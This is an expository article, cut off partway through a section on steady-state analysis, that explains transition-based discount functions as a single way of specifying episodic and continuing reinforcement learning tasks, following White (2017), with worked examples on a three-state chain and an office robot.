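# Transition-based discount functions as a single way of specifying reinforcement learning tasks

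## Background: returns, discounts and two kinds of task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Before learning starts, someone has to specify the task by deciding which events bring reward, how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and when, if ever, to stop counting. Researchers have mostly used a constant discount to weight later rewards and a special end state to stop the count. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2017) proposed doing both with a discount set for each transition.

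### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. $\Pr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1 over $s'$. Each transition also has a reward, $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

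White uses the example of a chain of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The agent starts in $s_1$ and can go left or right. Every step brings a reward of −1, and the run ends when the agent goes right from $s_3$. Suppose also that moves never fail and that going left in $s_1$ leaves the agent where it is. The shortest run then takes three steps and gives a total reward of −3.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards after time $t$. Because the policy and the transitions can both be random, the return can vary from run to run. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is therefore defined as the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. For the policy "always go right", counting steps gives the chain's three values as −3, −2 and −1.

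Counting no longer works for a policy that goes right three times out of four and left otherwise, because such an agent may wander for a long time. The Bellman equation gets round this by relating each state's value to the values one step later:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, which is 1 for now. In $s_3$ the agent receives a reward of −1, and then the run ends with probability 3/4 or the agent moves to $s_2$ with probability 1/4. So $v(s_3) = -1 + \tfrac14 v(s_2)$. Similarly, $v(s_2) = -1 + \tfrac34 v(s_3) + \tfrac14 v(s_1)$ and $v(s_1) = -1 + \tfrac34 v(s_2) + \tfrac14 v(s_1)$. Solving these three equations gives values of about −5.04, −3.70 and −1.93 for $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The wandering adds about two steps, on average, to a run from the start.

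Most learning methods use this equation. They work without the transition probabilities by using each observed transition to move the estimate for the old state slightly towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new one. This is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Many methods estimate action values instead of state values. The action value, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

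### The constant discount

In the chain, the sum of rewards stops because the run stops. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step and never stops, the plain sum is infinite, and so is the sum for an agent that gets 2 per step. Comparing the two totals is then useless. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a power of a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next reward keeps its full weight, the second has a weight of $\gamma$, the third has a weight of $\gamma^2$, and so on. The return is then the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the following step:

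$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 per step, the terms are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Their sum satisfies $G = 1 + 0.9\,G$, so $G = 10$. For any $\gamma$ below 1, a constant reward of 1 gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. If rewards are bounded, the infinite sum is finite for any such $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

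The discount also changes what the agent prefers. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a final reward of 1 with a discount of 0.99, which is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Without discounting, some tasks give the agent no reason to hurry. Sutton and Barto ask their readers why a robot shows no sign of improving at escaping a maze when it earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. Every escape has a return of 1, however many steps it takes.

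Murphy also mentions that the discount $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The chance that it is still running after $k$ steps is then $\gamma^k$, which is the weight that discounting puts on a reward $k$ steps away. A discount of 0.9 therefore gives the same expected total reward as using no discount but ending the interaction with probability 0.1 at each step, in which case it lasts about ten steps on average.

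### Episodic and continuing tasks

Textbooks divide tasks into episodic and continuing. An episodic task breaks into separate runs, called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the agent returns to a standard starting state or one drawn from a fixed distribution. Sutton and Barto use a single terminal state for both wins and losses in a game, because the next episode begins the same way after either and the two outcomes already give different rewards. A continuing task has no such breaks. Sutton and Barto's examples are the control of an industrial process and a robot with a long life. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) adds inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management, where the designer cannot reset the world to a starting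 point.

The conventional return for the continuing task is the infinite sum of rewards with a constant discount below 1, though some researchers use the average reward per step instead. For the episodic task, it is a finite sum up to the last step $T$, often with no discount. To write both in one notation, Sutton and Barto add an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. In the chain, going right from $s_3$ would lead to this fourth state. The rewards on the direct route are then −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, …, and the infinite sum is still −3.

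An absorbing state gives the correct return, but an agent in one can never begin a second episode. In practice, as White notes, the learning program "teleports" the agent back to the start, a jump that the transition probabilities don't include.

Whether a task is episodic or continuing is often the designer's choice rather than a fact about the environment. Sutton and Barto show this with a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. In the episodic version, the agent earns 1 for each step without a fall, so the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. In the continuing version, the agent earns −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, so the return is roughly $-\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of steps before the fall. At a discount of 0.9, this is about −0.35 for ten steps and −0.12 for twenty (ignoring any later falls). In both versions, the return is higher the longer the pole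 stays up.

Sometimes the choice changes which policies are optimal. Suppose we remove the ending from the three-state chain, so that going right from $s_3$ leads back to $s_1$, and use a constant discount of 0.9. Every step still gives a reward of −1, so every state has a value of −10 under every policy, and the agent has no reason to go right. The states, moves and rewards are the same as before, but the agent had a reason to go right only because nothing counted after the exit.

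The same change in the rewards can also affect the two kinds of task differently. Adding 2 to every reward in the endless chain raises each value by 20, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the episodic chain with no discount, the quickest run earns 3 after the same change, but an agent can accumulate reward without limit by moving between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever.

Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters for current algorithms. They took standard episodic benchmarks, including five simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as possible, and turned the reset after a fall or a flip into an ordinary transition with a penalty of −10, so that rewards after the reset also counted. On these continuing tasks, agents trained on them did better than agents trained on the episodic versions, because they accepted more resets to get higher rewards. This shows that the two specifications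 lead to different behaviour in the same robot. It doesn't show that the continuing version is better, since the test used the criterion that the agents trained on that version had learned to optimise. Wan and colleagues also describe deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, as underexplored in continuing tasks but well understood in episodic ones.

### What the division costs

The most visible cost is in the definition of the return. Sutton and Barto say outright that the return has "several different definitions depending upon the nature of the task". Their combined formula is

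$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

with the condition that either $T = \infty$ or $\gamma = 1$ is allowed, but not both. That is one formula on paper, though the reader still has to know which kind of task is at hand before using it. The book also keeps two symbols for the set of states, one with the terminal state and one without.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* proves that TD learning converges when the value estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state. The proof assumes a single endless trajectory, a constant discount $\gamma$ strictly below 1, and a Markov chain that keeps revisiting every state. It relies on the discount being below 1 to show that each average update moves the weights towards their limit. The error bound also depends on the discount. The distance between the learned values and the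 true ones is at most $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest distance that the features allow, where the trace parameter $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, sets how far an update relies on later rewards rather than on the current estimate for the next state. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 10.

An undiscounted episodic task violates two of these assumptions. An agent in the absorbing state never returns to the other states, and at a discount of 1 the denominator of the bound is zero. Treating the reset as a normal transition would bring the agent back to every state, but with a discount of 1 the sum of rewards would then never end. The same line of reasoning extends to undiscounted chains with an absorbing state, but it has to be worked out separately, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy refer the reader to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for that case.

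The second half of Sutton and Barto has the same duplication, and it warns that the two cases "must be treated separately in formal analyses" once values are approximate. In a continuing task, how often the agent visits a state is the long-run share of time it spends there, but in an episodic task it has to be found by solving a system of equations that includes the probabilities of the starting states. The book also gives two proofs of the policy gradient theorem, a formula for how performance changes as the policy's parameters are adjusted. Episode endings are only part of the reason for the second proof, since the continuing version measures performance by average reward and would need some changes anyway.

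Then there is the code. Q-learning, one of the oldest and best-known algorithms, has a one-line update:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,\big[\,R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $S'$ is the next state. Around that line, Sutton and Barto need several pieces that exist only because episodes end. The program sets the terminal state's values to 0 in advance, runs an outer loop that puts the agent in a starting state, and runs an inner loop that checks for the terminal state after every step. In their episodic version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, with approximate values there is an explicit branch: if the next state is terminal, update towards the reward alone, skip the choice of a next action and go to the next episode. Their continuing version of Sarsa is a single unbroken loop with no branch (and, again, an average-reward update). Actor–critic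 methods, which learn a policy and a value function together, get two boxes of pseudocode as well.

These special steps are easy to get wrong, and a mistake can make the value estimates diverge. Suppose a program for the three-state chain omits the branch and treats the start of the next episode as the state that follows $s_3$. Under "always go right", the correct target for $s_3$ is $-1$, but the program would use $-1 + v(s_1) = -4$. That error would spread back to $s_1$ and make the next target even lower. The estimates would fall without limit, because the equation $v(s_1) = -3 + v(s_1)$ has no solution.

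Most practitioners learn these conventions once and stop noticing them, but the definitions suggest that episodic and continuing tasks are more alike than their separate treatment implies. A constant discount of 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step, and Sutton and Barto advise treating discounting as a form of termination when counting visits to states. The end of an episode is also a stop, one that happens with probability one at a terminal state. A single definition of the return, with one kind of discount, might therefore cover both kinds of task.

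## The definition: a discount on every transition

White starts by splitting the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem into an environment and an RL task. The environment, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Pr)$, consists of the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. The RL task, $(\mathcal{P}, r, \gamma, i)$, is what a designer adds to specify what the agent should learn in that environment. The reward and everything that determines when an episode ends now belong to the task.

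### The four parts of a task

$\mathcal{P}$ is a set of policies. A designer who only wants a prediction, such as how long a robot will take to reach its charger if it keeps driving as it does now, puts one policy in the set and asks for its values. A designer who wants the agent to find a good policy includes all the candidates, for example every policy that a given neural network can represent.

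The reward function is $r(s,a,s')$, as before.

The transition-based discount $\gamma(s,a,s')$ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each transition, which is a combination of state, action and next state. This number multiplies every reward the agent receives after that transition. A designer can set it to 0.99 on almost every transition and to 0 on a particular one.

The interest function $i(s)$ gives each state a non-negative weight for how much it matters that values there are accurate. It does not affect the true values, which depend only on the policy, the rewards, the discounts and the transition probabilities. It matters when the agent cannot represent every value exactly. The interest is typically 1 in every state. If the agent needs a good policy in only part of the environment, White suggests an interest of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

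### Two tasks in one office

White gives the example of an office where one agent has to reach the kitchen and another the conference room. Suppose the kitchen task gives a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for every other step, with a discount of 0 on any transition into the kitchen and 0.9 on all others. The conference task has the same rewards and discounts, with the conference room in place of the kitchen. The floor plan and the chance that a wheel slips are the same for both tasks, so $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\Pr$ are too. If the two tasks also share a policy set and an interest function, they differ only in $r$ and $\gamma$.

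A robot might roll from a desk to the corridor, then to the hall, and then through the kitchen to the conference room.

| Step | Kitchen task: reward | Kitchen task: discount | Conference task: reward | Conference task: discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk → corridor | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| corridor → hall | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| hall → kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| kitchen → conference room | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

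Both agents can learn from this one walk. Entering the kitchen ends an episode of the kitchen task but is an ordinary step in the conference task. If the kitchen were an absorbing state, the robot could not have reached the conference room by this route, and the designer would have needed a separate environment for each task.

### The return

The return is still a sum of rewards, but the weight of each reward is now a product of discounts:

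$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Big( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma(S_{t+j}, A_{t+j}, S_{t+j+1}) \Big)\, R_{t+k+1}$$

For $k=0$ the product is empty and equals 1, so the first reward has full weight. Every later reward has a weight equal to the product of the discounts on the transitions before it. A transition's own discount does not affect its own reward. If $\gamma_{t+1}$ stands for the discount on the transition that brings $R_{t+1}$, the same definition becomes

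$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\, G_{t+1}$$

In the kitchen task, the four discounts on the robot's walk are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0.9. The return from the desk is therefore

$$G_0 = R_1 + 0.9\,R_2 + (0.9 \times 0.9)\,R_3 + (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0)\,R_4 + \cdots = R_1 + 0.9\,R_2 + 0.81\,R_3$$

The reward $R_3$, which comes with the terminating transition, has a weight of 0.81. Since $R_3$ is 1 and the two rewards before it are 0, the return $G_0$ is 0.81. $R_4$ and all later rewards have a weight of 0, so they don't affect $G_0$, however large they are. In the conference task, the same walk has a return of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

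The zero discount affects only returns that began before it. The return from the kitchen is $G_3 = R_4 + 0.9\,R_5 + \cdots$, with $R_4$ at full weight. The kitchen is therefore an ordinary state with its own value, and the next episode starts there.

If $\gamma(s,a,s')$ equals a constant $\gamma_c$ on every transition, the product of $k$ discounts is $\gamma_c^k$ and the formula gives the usual discounted return. If the discount is 0 on transitions that end an episode and 1 on all others, the formula gives the undiscounted sum of rewards up to the last step. The two cases in the textbook formula, an endless sum or a discount of 1, are therefore two settings of one function. The kitchen task is a third setting, with discounting inside an episode that ends. The return can still be infinite if every discount is 1 in an endless environment.

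### Random discounts

In an appendix, White allows the discount to be random as well, so each transition has a joint probability distribution over its reward and discount, $\Pr(r, \gamma \mid s,a,s')$. This changes very little for the value function.

Suppose a transition brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 10. Its discount is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The expected return is then 11 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the average is $0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 1 = 9$. A fixed discount of 0.8 gives $1 + 0.8 \times 10$, which is also 9. In general,

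$$\mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s,a,s'\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s,a,s'\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\gamma \mid s,a,s'\,]\; v(s')$$

This follows from the linearity of expectation. For a given $s'$, the value $v(s')$ is a fixed number that can move outside the mean, so only the mean discount for each transition enters the value function. The reward and the discount may be correlated, because the formula does not multiply them together.

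The argument holds only if the random discount carries no information about the future beyond what $s'$ already contains, which is the Markov requirement applied to the discount. Suppose a low discount tended to come with a flat battery, and the state did not include the battery's charge. The agent's expected return from $s'$ would differ between low and high discounts, so a single $v(s')$ could not describe both.

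A fixed function is therefore enough for a designer who cares only about expected returns, and White uses one in the rest of the paper to keep the notation simple. However, it does not preserve the spread of outcomes. If the state after the transition always yields 10, the fixed discount gives 9 every time, whereas the random one gives 1 a fifth of the time.

### The discount as a chance of continuing

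The random discount in that example amounts to a weighted coin flip that decides whether to continue. A transition-based discount can therefore be read as a probability of continuing, just as a constant discount can, except that the probability, $\gamma(s,a,s')$, depends on the transition.

The expected return is still the same as with discounting. For any fixed path, a reward that comes after $k$ transitions counts only if the task is still running after all $k$ coin flips. The flips are independent once the path is fixed, so the chance of this is the product of the $k$ discounts, which is also the reward's weight in the formula for $G_t$. The two versions therefore have the same expected return on every path, and so also when averaged over paths. On the robot's walk, the kitchen task has an 81% chance of still running when the robot enters the kitchen, and then it stops for certain.

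*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied this reading to a robot that learns many predictions in parallel. It defines $1-\gamma(s)$ as the probability that a prediction terminates on arrival in state $s$. The world can carry on after a prediction terminates. In the paper's example of a race, one prediction can terminate at the halfway point and another when the racer comes home for dinner.

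Under this reading, a lump sum at the end of a task can also be included in the ordinary reward. If the agent receives $z(s')$ for stopping in $s'$, which happens with probability $1-\gamma(s')$, the designer can add $(1-\gamma(s'))\,z(s')$ to the ordinary reward. White and Sutton (2017), in *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide*, give this formula for a task whose only reward comes at the end. (This is Adam White; Martha White wrote the 2017 proposal.) With a transition-based discount, the factor becomes $1-\gamma(s,a,s')$. The RL task therefore does not need the separate function for terminal rewards that the Horde system had.

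Gimbert and Zielonka, in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*, sketch a proof of the equivalence for a family of two-player games whose discounts depend on the state. In one version, play can stop at each state with a given probability, and the player then receives the reward for that state. In the other, play never stops, and the discounts along the way are multiplied into the payoff. Any pair of strategies has the same expected payoff in both versions. When every discount is below 1, they call the result "a well-known folklore fact".

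The two returns are equal only on average. In the earlier case of a reward of 1 per step and a constant discount of 0.9, the discounted return is always exactly 10, while the total reward in the stopping version averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Estimating the value from observed totals would therefore take many runs in the stopping version but only one in the discounted version.

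### Varying discounts before 2017

The idea that the chance of continuing can depend on what happens goes back at least to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. Two players repeatedly choose moves at the same time, and their moves affect both the payoff and the next state. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, every combination of a state and two moves has its own positive probability of ending the game, so the probabilities of the next state add up to less than 1. If $M$ is the largest payoff in a single step and $q$ is the smallest chance of stopping, the expected total payoff is at most $M/q$. This is the familiar bound $M/(1-\gamma)$ with $\gamma = 1-q$.

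A one-player model of this kind can reproduce the values of any task with a transition-based discount, provided that it allows stopping probabilities of 0, which Shapley did not. The conversion multiplies each transition probability by its discount and treats the missing probability as the chance of stopping. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with probability 1/2 each, and the discount is 0 on the way to A and 0.9 on the way to B. In the stopping model, the agent moves to B with probability 0.45, never moves to A, and stops with probability 0.55. All values stay the same, so in this sense the mathematics of transition-based discounts is much older than 2017.

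However, the stopping model leaves out the fact that the environment moves on to A half the time. In Shapley's games, play ends at that point. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, a later paper, describes termination with probability 1 as a condition of Shapley's original concept. But an RL agent continues from A and can keep learning there, for this task and for others.

Semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take variable amounts of time, are another precedent (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*). With a discount of 0.9 per unit of time, an action that lasts three units multiplies all later rewards by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and one that lasts five units multiplies them by about 0.59. The duration can depend on the state, the action and the outcome, so this factor can too. If the duration is itself random, the rule for random discounts applies. For example,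 if durations of two and four units are equally likely, the factor is the average of 0.81 and 0.656, which is 0.733. But the environment determines the duration and therefore the factor, so a designer cannot set it to 0 to end an episode.

Within reinforcement learning, researchers varied the discount by state alone. Sutton (1995), in *TD Models*, built models that predict at a mixture of time scales for an agent with fixed behaviour. In these models, a number $\beta$ for each state controls whether a prediction extends beyond that state. Koranne (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (2 of 4)*, summarises a wall-following example in which $\beta$ is 0 in a few special states and 1 in all others, while an ordinary discount of 0.9 applies throughout. *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning* describes an extension from pure prediction to the choice of actions.

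In 1999, Sutton and colleagues introduced options, which are courses of action that may last many steps. Options also combine a constant discount with a number $\beta(s)$ for each state, but here $\beta(s)$ is the probability of stopping in $s$, the reverse of its meaning in 1995. *GQ(lambda)* (2010) presents an algorithm that can learn predictions about options while the agent follows a different policy. It also uses a stopping probability $\beta(s)$, which the Horde paper replaced with $\gamma(s) = 1-\beta(s)$. Sutton and colleagues describe this change as purely notational.

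The July 2014 revision of White and Sutton's guide already contains most of the components of the RL task. It uses a target policy, a reward function and a discount function to specify a prediction. It also includes an interest function, but lists it among the settings for the approximation. The reward already depends on the whole transition, $r(s,a,s')$, but the discount depends on a single state.

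White lists the RL task formalism and transition-based discounts among the paper's new contributions. The claim for the formalism needs some qualification, because the Horde paper had already separated predictive questions from the world they are about. Horde did this for questions posed alongside a main problem, and the main problem could still have real terminations and resets. White specifies the main problem in the same way as Horde's questions. The acknowledgements thank Hado van Hasselt for discussions about transition-based and probabilistic discounts, so those ideas may predate the 2017 paper.

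The discount is new in combining two features of earlier ones. As in semi-Markov models, it can depend on the whole transition, and as in Horde, the designer can choose it freely without interrupting the environment. In the three-state chain, for example, the designer can end an episode when the agent goes right from $s_3$ to $s_1$ without also ending one when it goes left from $s_2$ to $s_1$.

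## Ending an episode without adding states

White uses the three-state chain to compare several ways of ending an episode. Going right from $s_3$ now also returns the agent to $s_1$ for the next episode. White does not say what going left in $s_1$ does, so we again assume that the agent stays there. The discount is 1 except where an episode ends, so the correct values for the policy that goes right three times out of four are still about −5.04, −3.70 and −1.93.

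A designer can get the correct values with an absorbing state, with a transition-based discount, or with an extra state and a state-based discount, $\gamma_s(s')$, which depends only on the state the agent enters. Without the extra state, a state-based discount gives wrong values.

| Encoding | Added states | $v(s_1)$ | $v(s_2)$ | $v(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state | 1 | −5.04 | −3.70 | −1.93 |
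| $\gamma(s_3,\text{right},s_1)=0$ | 0 | −5.04 | −3.70 | −1.93 |
| Extra state $s_4$ with $\gamma_s(s_4)=0$ | 1 | −5.04 | −3.70 | −1.93 |
| $\gamma_s(s_1)=0$ | 0 | −2.62 | −2.15 | −1.54 |
| $\gamma_s(s_3)=0$ | 0 | −3.11 | −1.78 | −3.78 |

### The absorbing state

An absorbing state after the exit gives the correct values but misrepresents the long-run behaviour of a real learning agent. A policy's stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which here is 100% for the absorbing state and 0% for the other three states. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution degenerate and of limited use for designing or analysing algorithms. The average reward per step is just as uninformative because it is zero for every policy that eventually terminates, as De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in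 *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*. An actual agent in the chain keeps returning to $s_1$ and averages −1 per step.

The absorbing state is still useful for reasoning about values. De Asis and colleagues study a method that subtracts an estimate $b$ of the average reward from every reward. In an episodic task, this shift can change which policy is best, as adding 2 to every reward did earlier. They avoid this by also subtracting $b$ from the endless zero rewards in the absorbing state, so that every return shifts by the same amount. The absorbing state then has a value of $-b/(1-\gamma)$.

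For example, suppose the chain has a discount of 0.9 inside the episode and we add 2 to every reward, so that $b=-2$. The absorbing state is now worth 20. The return of the quickest run rises by exactly 20, from $-1-0.9-0.81=-2.71$ to $1+0.9+0.81+0.729\times 20=17.29$. A designer can get the same return without the absorbing state by ending the episode with a zero discount and adding a further $0.9\times 20=18$ to the exit reward.

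### A zero discount on the exit

With a transition-based discount, the designer sets $\gamma(s_3,\text{right},s_1)=0$ and leaves every other discount at 1. The value of $s_3$ is then

$$v(s_3)=\tfrac34\,[-1+0\cdot v(s_1)]+\tfrac14\,[-1+v(s_2)]=-1+\tfrac14\,v(s_2)$$

This equation is the same as in the episodic chain, and the equations for $s_1$ and $s_2$ are also unchanged. The return to $s_1$ is now an ordinary transition, so the agent cycles through the chain indefinitely.

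The stationary distribution also becomes informative. The agent spends about 38% of its time in $s_1$, 35% in $s_2$ and 26% in $s_3$. It leaves $s_3$ by the exit three times out of four, so it ends an episode on about 20% of all steps, or once every 5.04 steps. This matches the start state's value of −5.04, since each step gives a reward of −1.

### An extra state with a zero discount

A designer who has only state-based discounts can add a state $s_4$ between the exit and the start. Going right from $s_3$ leads to $s_4$, and every action in $s_4$ leads to $s_1$. Setting $\gamma_s(s_4)=0$ ends the episode on entry to $s_4$, and all other states keep a discount of 1. Unlike an absorbing state, $s_4$ holds the agent for only one step.

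That step happens in every episode, so the agent spends about 17% of its time in $s_4$. If the agent estimates values from features of the states, it would also learn an unneeded value for $s_4$, and White warns that this could waste capacity and make the estimates for other states worse. The remedy is to give $s_4$ the same features as $s_1$, or to set all its features to zero.

### Why the original three states are not enough

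Without $s_4$, the natural choice is $\gamma_s(s_1)=0$, because the agent enters $s_1$ when an episode ends. Going right from $s_3$ then has the correct value of −1. But the agent also enters $s_1$ when it goes left from $s_2$, and that move now has a value of −1 as well. The correct figure is $-1-5.04=-6.04$. Going left in $s_1$ has the same problem, because the agent enters $s_1$ again by staying there. The three equations become

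$$v(s_1)=-1+\tfrac34 v(s_2),\qquad v(s_2)=-1+\tfrac34 v(s_3),\qquad v(s_3)=-1+\tfrac14 v(s_2)$$

Their solution is about −2.62, −2.15 and −1.54. The predicted number of steps from $s_1$ to the exit is barely half the true number, because the prediction stops at every move to the left end of the chain.

White also considers $\gamma_s(s_3)=0$. This cuts off the return one step too early, when the agent enters $s_3$, and not at the exit. The state next to the exit therefore gets the lowest value of the three, −3.78.

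No other choice of state-based discounts works either. The correct value of $s_1$ satisfies $v(s_1)=-1+\tfrac34 v(s_2)+\tfrac14 v(s_1)$. A state-based discount would multiply $v(s_2)$ by $\gamma_s(s_2)$ and $v(s_1)$ by $\gamma_s(s_1)$ on the right-hand side. Both values are negative, so a discount below 1 on either would make the result too high, and both discounts must be 1. But then the move from $s_3$ to $s_1$ also has a discount of 1, and the episode never ends.

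Under the policy that always goes right, the error from $\gamma_s(s_1)=0$ disappears and the values are −3, −2 and −1, because the agent then enters $s_1$ only through the exit, exactly when the episode ends.

That is little comfort to an agent that is trying to improve its policy. In $s_2$, it would compare going right, which is worth −2, with going left, which appears to be worth −1. In $s_1$, going left also appears to be worth −1, because the return stops after one step. The best policy under this discount is to stay in $s_1$ forever, paying 1 on every step and never reaching the exit. (White's taxi gets stuck in a similar loop under a state-based discount.)

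A state-based discount is enough when every transition into a given state should have the same discount. The kitchen task in the office is an example, since entering the kitchen from any direction ends the episode. The chain is different because the next episode starts in $s_1$, but the agent can also return to $s_1$ during an episode.

### The equivalence theorem

The trick with $s_4$ works for any transition-based discount. White proves this by adding one hypothetical state, $f_{sas'}$, for every combination of state, action and next state. When the agent takes action $a$ in $s$, it moves to $f_{sas'}$ with the original probability $\Pr(s,a,s')$ and receives the original reward. From there, every action takes it to $s'$ with a reward of 0. The state-based discount is $\gamma(s,a,s')$ on entry to $f_{sas'}$ and 1 on entry to any original state.

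The values come out the same because the second half of each move changes nothing. The hypothetical state has a value of $0+1\cdot v(s')=v(s')$. The value of an original state is therefore

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\Pr(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma(s,a,s')\,v(s')\,\big]$$

which is the Bellman equation with a transition-based discount.

The theorem also covers the stationary distribution, which White describes as a gap in earlier theory. Each original step now takes two steps, so the agent spends half of its time in hypothetical states. If $d(s)$ is the share of time in $s$ before the change and $\bar d(s)$ is the share afterwards, then

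$$d(s)=\frac{\bar d(s)}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal S}\bar d(i)}$$

In the chain, the shares for the three original states fall to about 19%, 18% and 13%. Dividing each share by their sum, one half, gives the previous shares.

These shares matter because many learning methods weight errors by how often the agent visits each state. White therefore also requires the features $\mathbf{x}$ to satisfy $\mathbf{x}(f_{sas'})=\mathbf{x}(s')$, so every hypothetical state has the same estimated value as the state it leads to. The hypothetical states leading to $s'$ are together visited as often as $s'$ itself, so the relative weight of each estimate stays the same.

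The enlarged environment still differs from the original for TD learning with a trace parameter $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The agent takes two steps where it used to take one, so it applies $\lambda$ twice. A setting of 0.9 in the enlarged environment acts like 0.81 in the original, which can lead to different approximate values. The designer can correct this by using $\sqrt\lambda$. The theorem concerns the true values and the stationary distribution, which don't depend on $\lambda$.

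With $n$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the enlarged environment has $|\mathcal A|n^2+n$ states. For the chain, that is 21 states, 18 of them hypothetical. Only six of those 18 correspond to moves that can happen, and $s_4$ alone is enough to end the episode. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions could need 4,001,000 states, but if each action has at most two possible outcomes, no more than 8,000 of the hypothetical states are reachable. White acknowledges that a smaller construction is possible when many transitions share a discount, but prefers the simpler proof.

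If the designer may add states, a state-based discount can express every task that a transition-based one can. White describes the two as having "equal representational abilities". A transition-based discount makes the description more compact, and the environment can stay the same when the task changes.

### What added states cost

The added size of the environment is rarely a serious problem for an ordinary episodic task, although White lists it first among the disadvantages. One more state hardly matters if the environment already has thousands. The programmer does have some extra work, which is to store $s_4$, choose features for it, and either update its value or skip the update. Anyone who needs the stationary distribution also has to remove $s_4$ and rescale the remaining probabilities.

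Adding states becomes a bigger problem when several learners share one environment. Suppose one learner in the chain predicts the number of steps until the exit, and another predicts the number of steps until the agent next goes left in $s_1$ and stays there. With transition-based discounts, both use the same three states. The first learner sets a discount of 0 on $(s_3,\text{right},s_1)$, and the second sets it on $(s_1,\text{left},s_1)$. With state-based discounts, the first learner needs $s_4$ after the exit, and the second needs a different extra state for the failed move.

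The programmer can give each learner its own version of the environment or put all the extra states into one shared environment. White argues that separate versions complicate the code and make it harder to share features and computation. They also complicate the theory, because a proof about the whole set of learners has to cover several environments. These problems apply especially to off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about policies other than the one it is following, often with many different discounts, as in Horde.

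White's list also includes two problems that have more to do with separating episodes than with adding states. One is the duplication of algorithms, as with the two versions of Sarsa. The other is in experiments, where researchers tend to report episodic results by the number of episodes and continuing results by the number of steps, which makes them hard to compare. Researchers also usually limit the length of an episode. White argues that too low a limit can unfairly penalise an algorithm that is slow to reach the goal in the first few episodes but then learns faster than the others. White proposes limiting the total number of steps instead and letting the agent complete as many episodes as it can.

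These are good reasons to treat successive episodes as one stream of experience, but weaker reasons to prefer a transition-based discount, because the chain with $s_4$ also produces an unbroken stream.

### Steady states with real terminal states

Huang's analysis uses state-based discounts and keeps terminal states in the environment, an approach White advises against. Huang starts by distinguishing two environments. The agent makes decisions in one that stops after a finite number of steps, and it learns in one that repeats such episodes endlessly. Researchers had mostly modelled the first, although the agent's data come from the second.

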